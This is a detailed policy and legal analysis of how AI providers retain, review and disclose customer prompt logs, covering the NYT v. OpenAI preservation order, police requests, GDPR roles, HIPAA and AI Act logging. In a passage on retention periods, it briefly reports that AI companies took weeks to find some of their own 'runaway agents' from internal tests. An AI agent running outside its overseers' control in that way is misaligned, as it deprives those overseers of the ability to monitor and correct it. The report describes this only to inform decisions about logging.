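One reason is the amount of work. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Spending five minutes on each ban would have occupied about 116 people full time for those six months. If they had also cleared nine innocent accounts for every one they banned, Anthropic would have needed about 1,160. Since Anthropic lists no moderation company, its software probably made most of these decisions. A developer that wanted people to check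 more of such decisions could hire an outside firm much faster than it could recruit and train staff.

Outside firms can also supply reviewers for many languages. A reviewer who doesn't know Tagalog might mistake a joke for a threat, or miss a slang word for a drug. The developer could have its own model translate the prompt, but the reviewer would then rely on one AI system to check the judgement of another.

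Some cases need expert knowledge. A general moderator is unlikely to know whether a question about growing a virus comes from ordinary vaccine research, while a microbiologist might quickly tell. But a microbiologist who reviews prompts part time may also work for a university or company that competes with the customer, and could learn more from the customer's unpublished research than a general moderator would. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the customer's name and checking each expert's other jobs, but the content of a prompt may still reveal who wrote it.

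Each additional firm that can read the logs gives an attacker more people to bribe or deceive and more computers to break into. Contracts and access logs help the developer investigate a leak, but they can't stop a reviewer from remembering what was on the screen or photographing it with a phone.

A customer that finds this risk unacceptable can try to avoid routine human review, for example by using OpenAI's Private Retention. Safety Retention allows such review, and OpenAI does not restrict it to its own employees. A law firm that moves to Safety Retention could ask OpenAI for a contract term limiting review to OpenAI employees.

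## Courts and police as readers of logs

A law firm can negotiate a contract that keeps outside reviewers away from its prompts, but a court can still order the provider to keep the text or hand it over. For four and a half months in 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep text that it had promised customers it would delete.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing OpenAI of copying its articles to train models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them for users. To prove that ChatGPT reproduced articles, the Times and other news organisations wanted its output logs. In January 2025, they asked Ona Wang, a magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI preserve all of these logs. She refused, but asked why OpenAI couldn't separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

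Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", because the company still had not said whether it would do so without an order. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider the order. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, also left it in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

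In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that this reasoning didn't apply to the API. API customers can't choose which abuse monitoring logs to delete, because OpenAI deletes them all on the same 30-day schedule. This seems right, but the court kept the API in the order. A company that used the API to translate its contracts could therefore have its text held because of what some ChatGPT users might have done.

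The table shows which customers the order affected, according to a notice from OpenAI's chief operating officer, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

| Product | Did the order cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored the chats |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes | OpenAI stored the text for up to 30 days or longer |
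| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The court excluded it on May 27 |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI listed it as unaffected |
| API endpoints with ZDR | No | OpenAI had no stored text to preserve |

The court's preservation order did not cover Enterprise or zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise conversations, so the court could have included them, but ZDR prompts no longer existed, so OpenAI could not have preserved them.

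### When the duty ended

OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the plaintiffs listed, most of them news sites.

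Lightcap says the stored data run from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open them. The data start in April, before the order, presumably because text from mid-April was not due for deletion until mid-May. Suppose a company sent OpenAI a contract through the API on April 20, 2025, expecting it to be deleted by May 20. OpenAI was still required to keep the contract that October, and the stipulation sets no date for deleting it.

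The parties disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available to it and was preserving text from the API and consumer ChatGPT. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats, including over a million that had been selected as evidence. They quote Wang as saying in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about how and whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI responded that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). A customer therefore can't be sure from the order alone that its 2025 logs still exist.

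### The fight over 20 million conversations

To get copies of the preserved logs, the plaintiffs needed OpenAI to produce them, and the two sides spent months arguing about how many. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organisations later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step.

OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to remove details that could identify users and then hand over the whole sample. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

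The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Because these conversations took place months before the preservation order, most of the text that reached the plaintiffs came from old chats that users had left in OpenAI's ordinary storage.

Stein compared the chats with secretly recorded phone calls and found that users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" the chats to OpenAI. *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, lists three safeguards that Stein considered adequate: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order limiting who could see the material.

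Removing those details was difficult. According to the News Plaintiffs, the version OpenAI produced in December contained over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. But a lightly redacted chat may still identify someone without naming them if it describes their rare illness, job and home town.

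In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, in an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that both sets date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

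PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one for every 830,000 conversations. The plaintiffs argue that the sample is skewed because OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of it. They also say it contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web.

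On September 4, 2026, all sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. He could send all or part of the case to trial in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for his ruling as of November 2.

Anthropic has also faced such a demand. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that Wang and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

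### What a legal hold can and can't reach

A legal hold is a duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit, which a provider can do only for text it has stored. The hold overrides the provider's deletion schedule, so a provider that promises to delete text after 30 days must keep it longer if a court or a pending lawsuit requires it.

This protects only the text that ZDR covers. If an insurer with ZDR has uploaded 50,000 claim files, OpenAI has those files, and a court could order the company to keep them. Lightcap exempts only ZDR customers, not those with Modified Abuse Monitoring, whose responses OpenAI may store as application state.

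A court might also order a provider to start storing text. Wang didn't order this for ZDR customers, but there is some precedent. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to preserve and produce data about its visitors that it had held only in its servers' memory. ZDR therefore protects a customer's past prompts better than future ones, though a customer who hears of such an order can stop sending prompts.

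### Does a customer-held log escape the demand?

If a bank keeps its log in its own cloud account, someone suing OpenAI or Anthropic would usually have to ask the bank for it. This makes bulk demands much harder. The Times could get 20 million conversations from OpenAI with one order, but to collect a similar sample from customers, it would have to approach thousands of companies separately, and each could object and try to protect privileged documents.

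A plaintiff may still be able to get logs in a customer's own account from the provider. In US civil cases, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The plaintiffs say OpenAI has taken the position that ChatGPT Enterprise logs don't meet this test, even though they are on its systems. If a court accepted that argument, it would apply even more strongly to logs in a customer's own account. But if the provider's software can open a customer's log to look for misuse, a plaintiff could argue that the provider controls the log. The court's decision might depend on whether the provider has a legal right to take a copy.

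Text stored under OpenAI's planned option, in which OpenAI keeps an encrypted copy and the customer controls the keys, would be easier for a court to obtain. The court could order OpenAI to stop deleting the copy, then order the customer to decrypt it.

Keeping its own log also creates a new risk for the bank. Suppose a manager asks the model to help draft a dismissal letter, and the dismissed employee later sues. Under the older form of ZDR, there might be no record of the prompt outside the manager's computer. With a customer-held log, the bank has a copy, and once it expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting anything relevant. The employee's lawyer can then ask for the prompt.

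Civil litigants can also subpoena a provider that isn't a party to their lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) promises on a page for lawyers to produce only what the law permits and to notify users before disclosure "where legally possible and appropriate". That notice may give the user a chance to object.

### What police request

Police usually need a search warrant to get prompts and responses from a US provider, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They can often get account details, such as a name or billing record, with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. Providers call requests for prompts and responses "content requests" and requests for account details "non-content requests".

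The figures below come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* for 2026, and Anthropic's report for late 2025. The numbers in brackets are requests that led to a disclosure.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
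| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in a year and a half, but they are still rare for a company with over a billion weekly users. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, while Wang's orders in the Times case covered 108 million conversations. The police requests are more intrusive for the people involved, because police learn whose conversations they are reading.

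A provider that keeps logs for 30 days may delete them before police get a warrant, so police can first ask it to preserve an account's existing records. Under US law, these requests generally last 90 days and can be renewed. Anthropic received seven of them, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Like a legal hold in a lawsuit, a preservation request covers only records that still exist, so it can't recover the prompts of a customer with zero data retention (ZDR).

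Anthropic believes police who want prompts from a bank's coding agent should ask the bank directly where possible. Police who suspect the bank's managers might prefer to serve a warrant on the cloud company that stores the bank's log, but whether that company could decrypt it would depend on how the bank manages its keys.

### Disclosure without a warrant

Providers can sometimes disclose data without a warrant or subpoena. OpenAI's December 2025 policy allows but does not require this when the company believes that someone could otherwise die or be seriously injured (OpenAI, 2025). The company received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. The figures don't show whether it judged the other nine insufficient or had no relevant data.

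These figures cover only requests that police sent to OpenAI, so they leave out cases in which OpenAI noticed something and could have called the police itself, which was the issue in Tumbler Ridge.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

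The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's software had flagged chats in which the user described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the chats did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

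In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its threshold more flexible and would now consider a referral even if a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April, and victims' families have sued the company.

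Keeping logs for longer would not have changed OpenAI's decision, since its employees had already read the relevant text. No one can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. But because OpenAI had stored and read the chats, people could reasonably ask why it hadn't acted on them. If it had deleted the chats unread, critics could have blamed it for not looking, but not for ignoring a warning from its own staff.

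This pressure is likely to make providers report more people, including many who are not dangerous. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year with similarly violent chats, and one belongs to a future attacker. With a strict threshold, the provider might report 20 accounts to the police and miss the attacker. With a looser one, it might report 300, including the attacker's, but police would also investigate 299 people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts they would never act on. Some users who need help might also stop talking about violent thoughts.

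The attacker used a consumer account, so ZDR played no part in the case. But a school with a customer-held log could face the same decision if a student described an attack to its tutoring chatbot. School staff would receive the alert, and they would have to read the chat and decide whether to call the police. OpenAI might know only that the school's account had produced a high-severity alert about violence, which wouldn't be enough for the police to identify the student.

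## Privacy law on keeping prompts to detect misuse

A court can order a provider to keep prompts. A provider that chooses to keep them needs a justification under privacy law if they contain personal data, which they often do. For example, a bank's coding agent may open a file of account holders' names. Those people have no contract with the model developer and may never have heard of it.

The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't protect a bank's secret trading formula. It also doesn't ban storing personal data for 30 days. Whether a provider may store it that long depends mainly on who decided to store the text and whether the provider could have caught the misuse with less text. Willing therefore oversimplifies in reporting that storing companies' proprietary data violates the GDPR.

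No regulator appears to have ruled on logs that AI providers keep to detect misuse, so companies have to work from general guidance. Much of it comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

### When a processor becomes a controller

OpenAI and Anthropic call themselves processors in the data processing addenda they sign with business customers. A processor must follow its customer's instructions, so a provider that remains a processor can't store text after agreeing to an instruction to store nothing.

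Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), a company's role depends on what it actually does, whatever label a contract gives it. The same company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also looks at who actually controls the processing.

According to the EDPB, only the controller may decide the purpose of the processing and its "essential means", which include what data to process, how long to keep them and who may have access. A processor may choose practical details, such as the software. For abuse monitoring, providers make several of the controller's decisions themselves. Anthropic, for example, chose the 30-day retention period, applied it to every prompt sent to a Covered Model, and decided who could review the text.

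A provider could reply that it offers a standard service, which the EDPB allows as long as the customer makes the final decision to approve it. A bank that turns on retention to use Fable 5 has arguably approved the 30-day period and so instructed Anthropic to store its prompts. In the EDPB's example, a municipality buys a worldwide cloud service for its schools, and the cloud company must follow the municipality's instructions on storage and deletion, even if they differ from its standard service. An AI provider can therefore refuse to sell a model without retention, but it can't accept a no-storage instruction and then ignore it.

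A processor works for its customer's benefit. Searching for stolen API keys fits that role well enough, but investigating whether the customer itself is planning an attack is harder to fit. The EDPB treats an accounting firm as a controller if the firm decides for itself, under the laws on auditing, what data it needs and how long to keep it. An AI company that checks its customers against its own usage rules resembles such a firm in some ways, although it may have no similar legal duty to do so.

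A provider is probably a processor when it answers a prompt and a controller when it keeps the text, against the customer's wishes, to enforce its own rules. If the customer has knowingly accepted monitoring, the provider could be either.

A processor that goes beyond its instructions and pursues its own purposes breaks the GDPR, and regulators can sanction it. A provider may lawfully be able to detect misuse by openly acting as a controller for that purpose. It would then need its own legal basis and, unless an exception applied, would have to inform the people whose data it holds. The bank would need a justification for giving its customers' data to another controller.

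### What the two addenda permit

The table compares OpenAI's addendum, in force since January 1, 2026, with Anthropic's, in force since February 24, 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's role | Processor | Processor |
| Customer's instructions | The addendum, the main agreement and the customer's settings | Documented instructions, including the addendum and the main agreement |
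| Abuse monitoring | No direct mention | Appears as a reason to keep data after the contract ends |
| Grounds for keeping data after the contract ends | A legal requirement | A legal requirement, a dispute with the customer, or a need to combat harmful use |
| Sensitive data | None intended, unless a user includes it unexpectedly | "None" |

OpenAI's February 2024 addendum listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the work OpenAI did on the customer's behalf. In it, OpenAI also promised to keep API data for no more than 30 days unless the law required it to keep copies. The current addendum contains neither statement. It counts the main agreement as part of the customer's instructions, and the May 2025 version of that agreement allowed OpenAI to use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A customer who signed both documents had therefore formally instructed OpenAI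 to monitor that customer.

A regulator might not accept such a general instruction. The EDPB wants the contract to describe the processing fully enough for an outsider to understand its content and risks. An outsider could not learn from the words "prevent abuse" that the provider will store nearly every prompt for a month. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, similarly found that the European Commission's contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough what personal data Microsoft 365 could collect, or for which purposes. That case concerned office software rather than misuse logs, and the Supervisor closed it in 2025 after the Commission made changes.

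Anthropic's grounds for keeping data after a contract ends also look weak. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the customer chooses whether a processor returns or deletes personal data at the end of the contract. The processor may keep a copy only if EU or national law requires it, with no exception for combating harmful use. Anthropic also gives priority over its own addendum to the EU's standard contractual clauses, a set of terms for sending data abroad, which have no such exception either. Where the clauses apply, a former customer would have a good argument that Anthropic must delete even flagged text, unless Anthropic holds it as a controller.

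OpenAI put a similar exception in its May 2025 main agreement. Its 2024 addendum had a clause that made the addendum prevail over the main agreement if the two conflicted, but the current addendum has no such clause.

Changing their terms can also cause legal problems for providers. The EDPB requires a processor to notify the customer directly of changes to the processing agreement and get the customer's approval; publishing the changes on a website isn't enough. Anthropic's procedure for Covered Models, in which an administrator accepts the retention terms, fits this requirement fairly well. The two-year limit for flagged text, which Anthropic added to a help page in July, would be harder to enforce against a European customer who learned of it only there. The same applies to OpenAI's service terms, which override a customer's agreement if the two conflict and were last updated on November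 13, 2026.

The EDPB expects a processor to point out each new subprocessor to the customer. Updating a list from time to time isn't enough. A company that never subscribed to OpenAI's email updates could therefore argue that a blog post wasn't proper notice of a new moderation firm.

### The legitimate-interests test

If the provider is a processor, it relies on its customer's legal basis for using the data. A bank that can lawfully use a model to answer account holders' letters would also have to justify the log the provider keeps.

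If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis. The people named in a bank's prompts have not consented to monitoring by OpenAI or Anthropic, so the provider would most likely rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, explains that this basis requires the provider to have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. A law requiring the provider to keep such records could supply a different basis.

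Misuse detection should meet the first condition, that the interest be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples of such interests include detecting fraudulent content or behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system. Anthropic names the threats it looks for, such as espionage and data extortion campaigns, and has documented real espionage. A provider that mentioned only "harmful use" would have a weaker case.

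Necessity is the hardest condition to meet. Stored text must help to detect misuse, and there must be no less intrusive way to detect it. The EDPB's opinion is not entirely clear about how well an alternative must work. Its main text refers to alternatives that would work "just as effectively", but a footnote quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who argued in 2008 that an alternative to a central database only had to work adequately, even if the database worked better.

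The choice between these standards could decide a dispute over a 30-day log. Suppose software that searches each customer's own log catches 90 of every 100 attacks, and software that searches a central log catches 98. Under the stricter standard for alternatives, the provider could keep the central log because it catches eight more attacks. Under the adviser's standard, a regulator could decide that catching 90 is good enough and tell the provider to delete the central log.

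Providers have made central storage of prompts harder to defend by developing alternatives to it. Now that Anthropic can look for misuse in a log that the customer holds, it has to explain why it needs its own copy of anyone's prompts. It could reasonably answer that many companies have nobody to review the alerts. But it would also need evidence that storage helps, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic's threat reports contain little such evidence.

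The last condition is a balancing test, in which people's reasonable expectations matter a lot. An account holder who writes to a bank might expect the bank's software to process the letter, but probably doesn't expect a model developer to keep a copy in case someone is planning a cyberattack. According to the EDPB, a sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. The account holder has even less reason to expect it if the bank has said that its AI supplier stores nothing.

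Under the test, the interests of third parties whom monitoring protects, such as a hospital that an attacker has targeted, count in favor of monitoring. Safeguards also help a provider's case. Anthropic, for example, limits who can review text, records each access and deletes most text automatically. However, the EDPB does not count measures as extra protection if the GDPR already requires them, so ordinary security and deleting data that is no longer needed add little to a provider's case.

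People also have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But account holders probably can't use this right against a log they don't know exists.

UK law is now somewhat more favourable to providers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of recognised legitimate interests, including the detection and prevention of crime, for which a controller can skip the balancing test, though the processing must still be necessary. A provider looking for cyberattacks could therefore have an easier case in the UK than in France, but a provider only enforcing a usage rule against legal activity would not.

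### How long, and for what else

Purpose limitation restricts how a provider can use a stored log. If the provider justifies storing it by the need to catch attacks, it can't later use the log to study which features customers like. Using the log to improve a misuse detector is easier to defend because it is closer to the original purpose.

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires the provider to keep only the data it needs, and storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs them in identifiable form. Neither principle sets a specific retention period. Thirty days is customary in the industry, but a provider would have to show why seven days would not be enough.

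Suppose that 95 of every 100 attacks a provider detects by comparing requests become visible within a week. If the provider keeps text for 30 days, it can catch some or all of the other five, but at any time it will hold more than four times as much text about people who have done nothing wrong than if it kept text for a week. This could be reasonable if those five attacks are serious enough, but a provider can't make that argument without measuring how many more attacks the longer period lets it catch.

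The AI companies took between eight and twelve weeks to find some of their own runaway agents, which may be a reason to keep logs like those agents' for longer. Those logs came from internal tests and probably contained far less personal data than customers' prompts, so the companies could keep them for longer without keeping customers' text.

### Full text, flagged text or a signal

Legal risk differs considerably between the three main designs. The amounts of text below come from the earlier example, in which a detector flagged 1,010 of a million requests.

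| What the provider keeps | Amount of text | Main legal difficulty | Prospects under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days | 1,000,000 requests | Almost all of it concerns innocent people, and a customer-held log may work well enough | Defensible if the customer accepted storage and the provider can prove the need; weak if the customer refused |
| Flagged text only | 1,010 requests | About 1,000 of the flags are wrong | Better, especially if the provider quickly deletes text it has cleared |
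| A safety signal | None | The signal may still point to a person and suggest a crime | Best, but the provider must still justify the scanning |

Keeping only flagged text is less intrusive, but a provider could argue that it needs the full text to catch attacks split across requests. Storing a false alarm for two years would be hard to justify, because the provider has no further use for the text once a reviewer has cleared it.

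Under the GDPR, a controller doesn't need access to the data, so a provider that receives only a signal can still be one. The EDPB gives the example of a company that hires a market research firm, tells it what to ask people and receives only statistics. The company is a controller because it decided why and how the firm would collect the data. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity from Private Safety Processing, but it presumably decides what the software looks for. If it does so for its own purposes, it could be a controller for the search of a log, even though its employees can't read that log.

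The signal itself may also be personal data. An alert about a freelance programmer's account would clearly identify someone, though one about a large bank's account might not. Labelling the programmer's alert "cyberattack" comes close to accusing them of a crime. Article 10 of the GDPR allows processing data about criminal offences only under official control or where the law authorises it, and UK law expressly extends its equivalent rule to alleged offences. Whether an automated score counts as an allegation is debatable.

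### Sensitive data and transfers abroad

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to health records, political opinions and some other kinds of data. To process them, a company must have an ordinary legal basis and also meet one of the conditions in that article, which do not include legitimate interests.

This makes the provider's role especially important for a hospital in Belgium, for example. If the provider is a processor, it can rely on the hospital's right to use records to treat patients, though the hospital would struggle to explain how a misuse log helps with treatment. If the provider is a controller, it needs its own condition for using them. The most promising is substantial public interest, but it applies only if EU or national law provides for the processing.

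A provider can't easily avoid the problem by saying it isn't looking for health data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set. A log of full prompts fits that description closely. Anthropic's addendum lists no sensitive data, but the hospital's prompts will contain some, so Anthropic and the hospital would be better off changing that entry than relying on it.

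Flagged text carries less of the same risk, and a signal without text carries the least, although a category such as "self-harm" would itself reveal something about a person's health.

Sending data abroad is subject to further conditions. A customer in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contracts with OpenAI Ireland, which may send data to other OpenAI companies under the standard clauses or where the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately. The EDPB points out that a processor also needs the customer's instructions to send data outside the EU. A customer who has allowed only European storage has therefore not allowed a safety log in the United States, and should be concerned that Google Cloud says it keeps logs of OpenAI's models there.

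The GDPR lets a processor depart from its customer's instructions when EU or member-state law requires it to. The OpenAI and Anthropic addenda extend this exception to any applicable law. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs. The addendum would let OpenAI obey such an order without breaking its contract, but under the GDPR a US order does not by itself release it from a European customer's instruction to delete. Zero data retention (ZDR) has a practical advantage in Europe because a provider with no log avoids this conflict.

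### Patient data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. A provider's duties depend on the kind of data, the state and the provider's own promises.

HIPAA, the health privacy law, sets no maximum period for storing prompts, but it limits how a supplier may use patient data under a business associate agreement. In a January 2024 version of its agreement, which a customer posted online, Anthropic promised to use only the minimum necessary patient data but could also use the data for its own "proper management and administration". HIPAA's rules allow this use without defining it. Searching for stolen keys probably qualifies. Keeping every patient's record for 30 days in case someone misuses the model is harder to justify on that basis, though Anthropic could argue that no responsible company would run the service without such checks.

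The agreement also let Anthropic rely on the customer's instructions when judging how much data was necessary. A hospital that turned on retention might therefore find it difficult to complain later that Anthropic had kept too much.

Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* provides for 30-day retention with Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorises ZDR. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the API only "with Modified Retention", so a hospital apparently can't use OpenAI's default 30-day log for patient data. The likeliest explanation is that HIPAA doesn't clearly settle whether such logs are allowed, and the companies have chosen different levels of risk. A clear prohibition would make Anthropic's arrangement unlawful, while OpenAI would have less reason to exclude the logs if HIPAA clearly allowed them.

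The US health department said in 2016 that a cloud company storing encrypted patient data is a business associate, and therefore covered by HIPAA, even if it has no key. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI's planned option of storing text under keys the customer controls. When the contract ends, a business associate must return or destroy patient data if feasible, and otherwise keep protecting it. A hospital should therefore ask what happens to flagged text.

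### Broken and quietly changed promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers. In January 2024, its staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could be liable for breaking privacy promises to their users and customers. A month later, they warned that a company might break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to give itself new rights over data. These warnings were not binding rules, but the FTC had already brought such a case in 2004, when it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, of applying a new privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

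Neither warning limits how long a company can keep logs. A company can store prompts for a year if it says so clearly and no other law forbids it. Anthropic's June rule was hardly a quiet change, since administrators had to accept it first, and it applied only to new requests. The looser wording in July is less clear-cut. If Anthropic had applied the two-year limit to flagged text it had collected under the June promise, the facts would start to resemble Gateway's.

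The FTC would have a simpler case against a host that advertised zero data retention but stored the text. It would only need to decide whether the promise was false or misleading and mattered to customers, not whether misuse detection justified the log.

A provider that wants to compare different customers' logs also has to consider its contracts. Anthropic promises not to combine a customer's personal data with data from other people, except where privacy law permits. OpenAI makes a similar promise for data covered by California's privacy law. These promises could cover fingerprints of similar prompts if the fingerprints still relate to identifiable people. The exception may cover security work, but a customer could ask the provider to confirm that in the contract.

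### Banks and their suppliers

The three main US federal bank regulators published joint guidance on outside suppliers in June 2023. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to someone else. Before signing a contract, the bank should examine the supplier's security and use of subcontractors. The contract should address who may use the bank's data and what happens to that data when the relationship ends, and the bank should keep checking the supplier after signing. The guidance lacks the force of law and does not prohibit a supplier from keeping logs.

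A bank could satisfy this guidance with either ZDR or a 30-day log, but the log requires more work. With a log, an examiner might ask which Anthropic employees could open the bank's prompts, how the bank would know if they did, and why it was satisfied with those answers. A bank that can't get access logs from its provider would have trouble explaining how it would know. With ZDR, the examiner might instead ask how the bank would investigate a runaway agent when the provider has no record.

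An employee could break confidentiality rules by pasting some documents into a prompt, even if the provider deleted them a second later. For example, federal rules limit who a bank may share its examiners' confidential reports with.

### Legal privilege

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A client can lose the privilege by showing those communications to an outsider, but usually keeps it when they are shared with a supplier that helps the lawyer and has promised confidentiality. This is why law firms can use cloud storage.

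In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a consumer version of Claude were not privileged. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy for consumers allowed the company to disclose such exchanges to others, so the defendant could not expect confidentiality. The defendant had also used Claude without his lawyers' direction.

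A law firm with a business contract is in a much stronger position, because the provider has agreed to keep its data confidential. The ruling doesn't settle whether a misuse log would change that. An opponent could argue that the firm gave up confidentiality by letting the provider's staff read flagged prompts for the provider's own purposes. The firm could answer that limited access doesn't end confidentiality, just as a landlord's right to enter an office in an emergency doesn't make every file there public. That answer would be more convincing if the contract let only a few people review prompts and bound them to confidentiality. If the provider kept no text, the firm would rarely need to make the argument.

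## Laws that require records and incident reports

The EU's AI Act and the new laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois require some companies to log events, monitor models after release or report serious incidents. A company can do all of these without keeping the text of its customers' conversations, so these laws don't require a provider to store client documents from a law firm that relies on zero data retention (ZDR).

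An event log might show that an agent ran a command at 2:14 p.m. and that the command failed, without including the prompt that led to it. A developer can monitor a released model by counting classifier alerts and studying complaints, and an incident report can be a single page.

US child protection law imposes the clearest duty to keep text. A provider that reports apparent child sexual abuse material must preserve the contents of its report for a year, but the law doesn't require it to search for such material or to store other users' prompts.

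### Event logs for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The purposes of these logs include identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, according to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the rule. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Systems that screen job applicants or decide who can borrow money are usually high-risk, while a coding agent normally isn't.

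The EU AI Act's logging rule specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. That log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. It doesn't have to include faces that matched nobody. For other systems, the Act leaves companies to decide which events are relevant.

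In practice, many companies log more than events. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, current systems typically record data such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. The paper argues that even these logs are inadequate for high-risk work because they don't show whether people properly supervised the system.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. The company that uses the system has a similar duty for the logs it controls.

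"Provider" here means the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, which may not be the model developer. Suppose a bank builds a tool that assesses loan applicants and runs it on Claude with ZDR. The bank is the provider of the high-risk system, and its own software can record the application number, the model version, the score and the employee who approved the loan. The bank can therefore meet its logging duty even if Anthropic deletes the prompt immediately.

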